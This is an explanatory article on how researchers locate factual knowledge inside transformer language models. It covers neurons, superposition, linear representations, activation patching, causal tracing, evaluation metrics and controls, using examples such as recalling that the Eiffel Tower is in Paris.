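# Finding which combinations of neuron activations carry a fact in a language model, and testing whether the fact is still recoverable

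## What it means for a model to carry a fact in its activations

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out in detail how a trained neural network computes its output. Factual recall is one of its well-studied problems. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model will usually continue with "Paris", although nobody programmed that sentence into it. The model consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training. When it runs on a prompt, it computes further numbers, called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. A fact here is a subject, a relation and an object (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris) that the model completes correctly, and researchers want to know which weights and activations carry it. This matters for unlearning, in which developers try to remove a fact by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if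 it had never been trained on certain data. A model that no longer outputs "Paris" may still hold the answer internally.

### From the prompt to the answer

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a running vector for each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a series of additions to these vectors. Each vector starts as the one stored for that token in a table. Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads, followed by the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final token, here "in", by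 an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

The vector for "in" starts out with nothing in it about towers. Attention heads supply the missing content, since they are the only components that move information between positions. At position $i$, a head assigns a weight $a_{ij}$ to every token $j$ up to and including $i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds

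$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the residual stream, where $x_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights. The weights $a_{ij}$ settle where the information comes from, and $W_{OV}$ settles what the head takes from there and how it writes it. An MLP layer works on each position separately. So in the Eiffel Tower prompt at least one head has to carry something about the subject to "in", or to a token from which another head can pick it up. Whether that something is already "Paris" when it travels, or only "Eiffel Tower", the architecture leaves open.

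A hidden state is the exact sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier heads and MLP layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it. If we treat the rescaling step before the unembedding (layer normalisation) as fixed, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the starting vector.

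### Neurons as pairs of vectors

Inside an MLP layer the input vector $x$ passes through a first matrix, then through a non-linear function $g$ applied to each number separately, then through a second matrix. Written out neuron by neuron, and leaving out constant terms, this is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{in}_u)\, w^{out}_u .$$

Neuron $u$ is thus a pair of vectors, $w^{in}_u$ and $w^{out}_u$. The dot product $x \cdot w^{in}_u$ (the sum of the products of matching entries) is large when the hidden state $x$ resembles $w^{in}_u$. The function $g$ turns this dot product into the neuron's activation; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector $w^{out}_u$ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, a neuron's input vector might match "Eiffel Tower" and its output vector might raise the logit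 of "Paris".

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and showed human annotators the 25 text prefixes that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", while others were topics, such as television shows. The neurons' outputs corresponded less closely to these prefixes. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector favoured most matched the actual next token of its top example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

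The same experiments are evidence against expecting one neuron per fact. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's total output favoured a token that no single neuron in it favoured, so the prediction came from the combination of neurons.

### Directions, projections and subspaces

Two neurons are enough to show what a combination of activations is. Suppose their activations are 2 and 1, so the activation vector is $(2, 1)$. A direction is a vector of length 1, such as $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection of the activation vector on $v$ is the dot product $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, a weighted sum of the two activations. The part of the activation vector that lies along $v$ is $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$. The remainder, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is at right angles to $v$, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8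 = 0$. An experimenter can therefore change either part without changing the other. For example, raising the projection from 2 to 3 gives $(1.8, 2.4) + (0.8, -0.6) = (2.6, 1.8)$, which changes the activations of both neurons but not the remainder.

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. The direction $v$ spans a line, and adding any direction off that line spans the whole plane. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, ten independent directions span a ten-dimensional subspace, and 4,086 dimensions remain. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along an axis, $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ in the plane, and the projection onto that direction is the neuron's own activation.

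Whether the choice of axes matters depends on the part of the model. Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, rotate those matrices to match, and get a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 of the residual stream to have a meaning of its own. This argument fails in the hidden layer of an MLP, because the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately and its result depends on the axes. For example, ReLU turns $(2, -1)$ into $(2, 0)$. But rotating $(2, -1)$ by 90 degrees first gives $(1, 2)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(2, -1)$. Researchers say that MLP neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not.

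In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They then rotated every matrix in a version of the model whose normalisation step has no preferred axes. Its performance barely changed, so the computation does not depend on the special coordinates. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model as training without the rotation under plain gradient descent, but a different one under Adam. A few residual coordinates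 therefore stand out, but there is no reason to think that they carry the fact being sought.

### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

The axes that correspond to individual neurons are meaningful, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that the activations represent, such as "this text is about Paris".

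Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours appear active at 0.31 and the two far corners at −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, but the 0.31 stays as noise, which is tolerable as long as the features rarely occur together. Elhage,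 Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

One reason to think that real language models carry facts in combinations of neurons is that they probably store more facts than they have neurons. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out, probably has information about more people than that. But the same paper found that individual neurons predicted features better than random combinations of neurons did. Usually between one and five neurons stood out for a given feature, followed by a long tail of weaker ones. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports studying neurons. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks designed to avoid relying on neurons by re-expressing activations as a larger set of rarely active directions, but the paper's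 title suggests that their advantage is small.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on how many neurons are needed to store features in superposition. Let $m$ be the number of features and $k$ the largest number active at once. A number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store all the features and read each one off with a dot product, up to a small error. For fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The $k^2 \log m$ bound is nearly the best possible, because a linear readout requires at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ neurons. With a non-linear readout, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ neurons are enough. Information can therefore be stored in an activation as a sum of directions even when a linear readout cannot recover it.

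Their framework also distinguishes the vector that writes a feature from the vector that reads it. Suppose one feature adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation and another adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. These vectors are not at right angles, so a dot product with $(1, 0)$ picks up some of the second feature. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ avoids this, because its dot product with $(1, 0)$ is 1 and its dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. The best vector for detecting "Paris" in a hidden state may therefore differ from the one the model adds to represent "Paris".

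### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method.

The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. The survey lists counterexamples to the strong form, which holds that models represent every feature they use as a linear direction. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form, which holds that some features are linear, is hard to refute because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it. More direct evidence about facts comes from GPT-J and OLMo 7B, where researchers could approximate the step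 from subject to object with a linear map for relations such as country and capital, but not for company and chief executive. Earlier work had found that models can learn both relations well. The difference seems to correlate with how often the subject and object occur together in the training text, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

A test for a fact may fail because of how the fact is described, even if the model carries the information. In a model trained to play the board game Othello, linear probes (small models that predict a piece of information from activations) were only 62 to 75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece. They reached 99% accuracy when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

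*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is really several claims. One is that adding a fixed vector turns "Rome" into "Paris", another is that a dot product can tell the two apart, and a third is that the relevant information fills a subspace of several dimensions. Evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Under the third claim, the circle of weekdays is no longer a counterexample, because a circle fits in a two-dimensional subspace, and this version seems more useful for anyone looking for a fact. The paper proposes stating every such claim for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, so a finding that one layer of GPT-J represents a fact about the Eiffel Tower linearly would apply only to that layer.

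### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a given behaviour, described as components and the signals between them. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a circuit might consist of MLP layers that add location information at "Tower", an attention head that moves it to "in", and later layers that raise the logit of "Paris". This example is a guess, and activation patching is the basic way to test such guesses.

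*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with two landmarks. An experimenter runs the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activation of one component, such as the output of one attention head. The experimenter then runs the model on the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

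Some patches succeed trivially. For example, overwriting the entire hidden state at "in" after the last layer must produce "Paris", because the unembedding receives nothing else. A patch is informative when it replaces little and still changes the answer. Patching a whole component may replace more than the city, because the component may also encode that the landmark is a tower or that it dates from the nineteenth century. Subspace patching is meant to isolate the city by replacing only the part of the activation in a chosen subspace.

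### Present, used and stored

The statement "the model has the fact at layer 15" can make any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the information is present in an activation there, that the model uses it there, or that particular weights there store it.

Information is present in a model's activations if a stated procedure, usually a linear probe, can extract it. It can be present even when the model answers incorrectly. In one test setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final-layer residual stream identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on the trials the model had answered incorrectly.

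To show that a model uses information in its activations, an experimenter has to intervene and watch the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits a 2021 method called amnesic probing with making explicit the distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses. The method removes the information a probe has found and then measures the model's behaviour. The 2021 results showed that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters for the task.

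Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, a task in which every relevant quantity is known. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but deleting the directions those probes relied on did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket back to its matching opening bracket lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Further tests on these models, which have two layers with one head each, suggested that depth and distance information does influence where the attention head attends. The deletion therefore showed only that the models could do without those particular directions, not that the depth information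 was unused.

A model may also use a fact that a probe fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers trained to count objects, patching some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

Probing and patching activations don't establish where a model's weights store a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J on 652 facts that it completes correctly. For each fact, the researchers scrambled the subject with noise and found the MLP layers whose activations did most to restore the right answer. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If the restoring layers stored the fact, editing should have worked best there, but it did not. The correlation between restoration and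 editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8%. One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that an edit can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway in the layer, whether or not the fact was stored there.

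## Choosing the fact, the contrasting prompts and the measure of success

Before Hase and colleagues could compare localisation with editing, they had to decide which facts GPT-J knows and how to score a change in its answers. They write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. A prompt states $s$ and $r$, and the model has to supply $o$. Since a model outputs one token at a time, experimenters often score only the first token of the answer. This fails when the right and wrong answers start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do.

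A single correct completion is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact. The model may output "Paris" because Paris is a common guess for any landmark. A model that has learned where the tower is may also continue with "the heart of Paris" and fail the test. Trying several wordings is therefore better. CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, supplies paraphrases of each prompt, preceded by unrelated text that should not change the answer.

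Researchers then usually drop the facts that the model gets wrong. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did so in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that look for facts inside models, partly because methods may be biased in different ways on wrong answers. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 262 questions, then measured the effect of their intervention on only the 109 for which the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

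### The contrasting prompt

Patching between two prompts can only find components whose activations differ between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark and its location. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country finds the components that determine which property of the landmark the model recalls. To study how the model recalls a landmark's location, the experimenter should therefore change only the landmark.

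The two prompts also need the same number of tokens. A patch copies the activation at, for example, the fifth token of one prompt to the fifth token of the other. If one landmark's name is a token longer, the end of that name lines up with "is" in the other prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built a set of 145 matched pairs called PairedFacts. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto), which are both 11 tokens long for GPT-2.

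One pair of prompts is rarely enough. If both landmarks are in Europe, for example, patching will not reveal the components that carry the continent. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, demonstrates a single patch between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum but notes that researchers repeat the experiment across layers, positions and prompt pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that differ only slightly when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

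### Adding noise or swapping the subject

In one common design, the experimenter corrupts the prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one activation at a time from the intact run to see which ones bring the answer back. One way to corrupt the prompt is to add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. The other way is to swap the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower.

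Zhang and Nanda compared noise and swapping on GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect on the answer had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapping. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. So the choice of corruption alone can determine whether factual recall seems to happen in these layers.

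Noise may give misleading results because the model never saw such vectors in training. On a task about names, Zhang and Nanda found that attention heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name put only 0.26 on it under noise, and 0.21 on the wrong name. This suggests that noise disrupts how the heads work as well as removing information. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can still recover the right answer. A noised prompt has no correct answer of its own, so the experimenter has to choose a wrong answer to compare with "Paris".

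Swapping has a different weakness. It hides whatever the two subjects have in common, so a weak effect may only mean that a component treats both landmarks alike. Noise also does not always give the sharper result. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the effects from swapping were up to four times more concentrated. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever a matching subject exists, but they do not claim that results from noise are illusory. They tested models of at most 6 billion parameters.

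They argue for swapping because both prompts are ordinary text and so produce ordinary activations. But a patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may be unlike anything the model normally computes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites later work showing that common interventions, including patching, often push activations outside their natural distribution. It also cites a finding that the measured effect of a patch includes interactions that grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. This is a reason to choose subjects that are as similar as possible.

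### Measuring the change

Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the base prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the source prompt, so that a successful patch turns "Paris" into "Rome". The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}).$$

Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to $e^{\mathrm{logit}}$, so "Paris" is $e^{\mathrm{LD}}$ times as likely as "Rome". A logit difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1, zero means the two are equally likely, and a negative value means "Rome" is more likely. The logits of other tokens don't affect these odds. On PairedFacts, GPT-2 XL had an average logit difference of 6.85, which corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1, but the right answer had an average probability of only 49%.

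Makelov and colleagues measure a patch by the fractional logit difference decrease:

$$\mathrm{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}.$$

Suppose a patch changes the logit difference from 3.5 to −0.7. The fractional decrease is $1 - (-0.7/3.5) = 1.2$, or 120%, and "Rome" is now about twice as likely as "Paris". A patch with no effect scores 0%, one that makes the two cities equally likely scores 100%, and one that makes "Paris" even more likely relative to "Rome" scores below 0%.

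Zhang and Nanda instead divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If the logit difference on the Colosseum prompt is −3.5, the same patch has covered 4.2 of the 7 points between the two prompts, so it can score 60% in their paper and 120% in another.

Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer, here "Rome". It can be close to zero even when the logits change a lot. Suppose a patch halves the logit difference on each of 100 prompts, from 3.5 to 1.75. The fractional decrease is 50%, but "Paris" is still almost six times as likely as "Rome", so the interchange accuracy is 0%. On the task about names, Makelov and colleagues found a patch with an average fractional decrease of 46.7% that changed only 4.2% of the answers. They argue that such a patch still matters, because several components usually contribute to an answer. Contributions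 to the logits roughly add up, so three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

Probability can misrepresent how much a component contributes to an answer, though it is a more familiar measure than logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there. Probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. For example, if swapping the subject has already reduced the probability of "Paris" to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than 3 percentage points.

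The choice of measure also affects which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token of their swapped prompts. The total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference.

Logit difference can mislead too. A patch that merely damages the model tends to flatten its predictions, which pulls the logit difference towards zero and the fractional decrease towards 100%, even though the patch hasn't supplied "Rome". Checking each city's score separately can help detect this.

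For edits to a model's weights, Hase and colleagues use the rewrite score. If $o'$ is the false answer that the edit should produce, the score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o') - p_{\text{before}}(o')}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o')}.$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51 has a rewrite score of $0.49/0.98 = 0.5$, half of the largest possible improvement. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to other wordings. A neighbourhood score measures whether the probability of "Rome" stays the same for similar subjects with the same true answer, such as the Louvre. In GPT-J, the editing method ROME had an average rewrite score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so a high score does not show where the fact was stored.

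### Sufficiency and necessity

Restoring an intact activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring back the output "Paris", given everything else in the run. To test necessity, a corrupted activation is put into an intact run. If the model then stops outputting "Paris", the original activation was necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "Paris" only when one attention head supplies "Eiffel" and another supplies "Tower". Restoring one head does nothing, because the other signal is missing, but corrupting either head removes the answer. If instead each head supplies the whole name and either one is enough, restoring either head brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. An experimenter who patches one head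 at a time will therefore miss the heads in the first case if they test only sufficiency, and in the second if they test only necessity.

Real models have partial backups of this kind. When an experimenter disables one component, later components may make up for some of the loss, so the disabled component looks less important than it is. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70% of the loss.

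As with the trivial patch after the last layer, a sufficient activation may not be where the model recalls the fact, because the model may have already recalled it in earlier steps.

When the experimenter swaps subjects, one patch tests both sufficiency and necessity, but for different answers. Putting the Colosseum's activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether that activation is sufficient for "Rome" and whether the one it replaces was necessary for "Paris". The logit difference combines the two effects, which is another reason to check each city's score separately.

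### Controls

A patch that changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome" may have little to do with the Colosseum's location. A simple check is to patch from a prompt about a different subject, such as a temple in Kyoto. If the model still answers "Rome", the patch pushes it towards Rome whatever the source.

Yona and colleagues used a control of this kind to test neurons that seemed to represent particular people or places. They replaced the name in each question with "X", gave X an average hidden state and activated the neuron they had found for the missing subject. The right answer was then among the top five tokens for 63.3% of the 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron and 1.8% with the average hidden state alone. They chose the activation strength separately for each subject, so the 63.3% may be inflated.

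Patching along a random direction tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect as the real patch. Replacing only the activation's component along that direction is too weak a control, because it usually changes very little. In a residual stream with 768 coordinates, the component of the difference between two activations along a random direction is typically only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 4%, of the difference's length. A fairer control moves the activation along the random direction by the same distance as the real patch.

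An optimiser used to find the subspace may find one that works in almost any network. Repeating the search on an untrained model, which has random weights and no facts, shows how much of the success comes from the search itself. Makelov and colleagues gave a single MLP layer random weights and still found a direction that, when patched, reduced the logit difference more than the direction found in the trained layer did. The success in the trained layer was therefore weak evidence about what that layer had learned.

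Held-out prompts show whether a search has only fitted its training examples. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, one setting uses half of the subjects for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same wordings throughout. Another splits the wordings and keeps the subjects the same. New wordings test whether the subspace carries the Eiffel Tower's location however the prompt is worded, while new subjects test whether it carries the locations of landmarks in general. Testing new wordings is strictly enough for a claim about one fact. But a subspace found from a single pair of landmarks could carry any difference between them, and testing new subjects helps to rule out differences other than location.

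Other facts about the same subject show whether the patch changed only the location. After a patch from the Colosseum, the model should still give the same answer to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's designer. If the answer changes, the patch has probably replaced the whole landmark. Huang and colleagues score both whether the target fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. With Tokyo as the source, the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" should change to "Asia", while the completion of "People in Paris speak" should still be "French". The experimenter has to choose these other facts carefully because some facts depend on each other. For instance, a city's country determines its continent, so a patch that changes the country may rightly change the continent too.

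## Locating the layers, token positions and attention heads involved

Each MLP layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, so researchers narrow the search to a few layers, token positions and attention heads before testing combinations of neurons.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching that Hase and colleagues later used. The experimenter runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the subject's starting vectors. The third run uses the same noise, but the experimenter restores one saved hidden state, at one layer and one token.

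Two differences in the probability of the right answer $o$ summarise the result. The total effect is what the noise takes away, and the indirect effect is what the restored hidden state $h$ brings back:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a grid of indirect effects. For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. The other strong region was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where restoring the hidden state trivially recovers the prediction.

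Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Restoring a hidden state at layer 3 also changes the input to every later MLP layer at that token, so it may affect the answer through those layers. To test this, the researchers froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values and restored the hidden states again. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. So in these noised runs, the answer depended on how the middle MLP layers changed the subject's hidden state.

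From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

The evidence for a single location is weaker than the averages suggest. Experimenters tracing MLP layers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which blurs the peak in the measured effect, and Zhang and Nanda found that this peak nearly disappears when the subject is swapped for another instead of having noise added to it. The location also varies between facts. Of the 652 facts that Hase and colleagues traced in GPT-J, many had their largest effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that editing methods usually change (4 to 9).

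### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Causal tracing shows where restoring a state helps, but it doesn't show what moves from "Tower" to "in", or when. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completes correctly. Together with later work, their results give an account in three stages:

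1. Early attention layers gather the subject's tokens at the last of them, so that the hidden state at "Tower" represents "Eiffel Tower". This stage comes from a study of athletes and their sports by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023).
2. Early MLP layers enrich that hidden state with many attributes of the subject, such as its city, its country and its material.
3. Attention heads at the last token of the prompt, which by then has information about the relation, query the enriched state and extract the attribute that the prompt asks for.

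Attention knockout gives evidence of the order in which information reaches the last token. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into the weights $a_{ij}$ with a softmax. Setting one score to $-\infty$ makes its weight exactly zero, so nothing passes directly between those two tokens in that head. Geva and colleagues did this for all heads in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, since information blocked in one layer could otherwise cross in the next. When they blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which state the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. The subject's tokens may still have exchanged information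 with the relation's tokens in layers below the blocked ones, so the method finds important connections but does not trace every route.

To see what the subject's hidden state contains, the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding matrix at each layer, as if that layer were the final one, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting vectors. Setting the outputs of ten neighbouring early MLP layers to zero reduced the later attributes rate by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less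 than 30%. This method is only approximate for early layers, because the unembedding matrix was trained on the final layer.

For the third stage, Geva and colleagues applied the same projection to what each attention layer adds at the last token. They counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts and in at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention-layer rate to 30.2%. Where extractions occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the attention layers were selecting it from many candidates. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some facts may therefore be stored partly in attention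 heads, as well as in MLP layers.

### Heads whose outputs add up to the answer

For nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer's output ranked the right answer first. One explanation is that no single component needs to rank it first. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how much each head adds directly to each token's logit, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so they could also split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

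They call a head a subject head for a given relation if, averaged over prompts, the subject contributes more than ten times as much as the relation to the logit of the right answer. In a relation head, the relation contributes more than ten times as much as the subject. The remaining heads are mixed. Subject heads raise the logits of much the same attributes of a subject whatever the prompt asks. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token mostly behave like relation heads, raising the logits of many possible answers without favouring the right one.

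Suppose that, for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a subject head adds 2 to the logits of "France", "Paris" and "iron", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "France", "China" and "Sudan". Neither head alone singles out "France", but together they add 4 to its logit and only 2 to each of the others. If nothing else differs, "France" is then $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as each of the other tokens. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, and illustrate it with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. The model could add 1 for multiples of 2, add 1 for multiples of 3 and subtract 1.5 from everything. The number 12 then gets 0.5, while 4 and 9 each get −0.5. The sign gives the right answer, although no part of the model tests for divisibility by 6.

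The additive motif affects what a patching experiment can find. Swapping one subject for another hides any effect the two share, so an experimenter who swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum will miss a relation head that raises "France" and "Italy" equally. Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads and found no average loss of performance, as expected if these heads ignore the subject. However, their dataset was small and handwritten, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

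The mechanisms Chughtai and colleagues found run in one direction, from subject to attribute. A head that reads "Paris" from the hidden state of "Eiffel Tower" does not help complete a prompt that describes Paris and asks for its tower. They offer this as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect, but the one-way mechanisms are still a reason to treat the two directions as separate facts when searching for either one.

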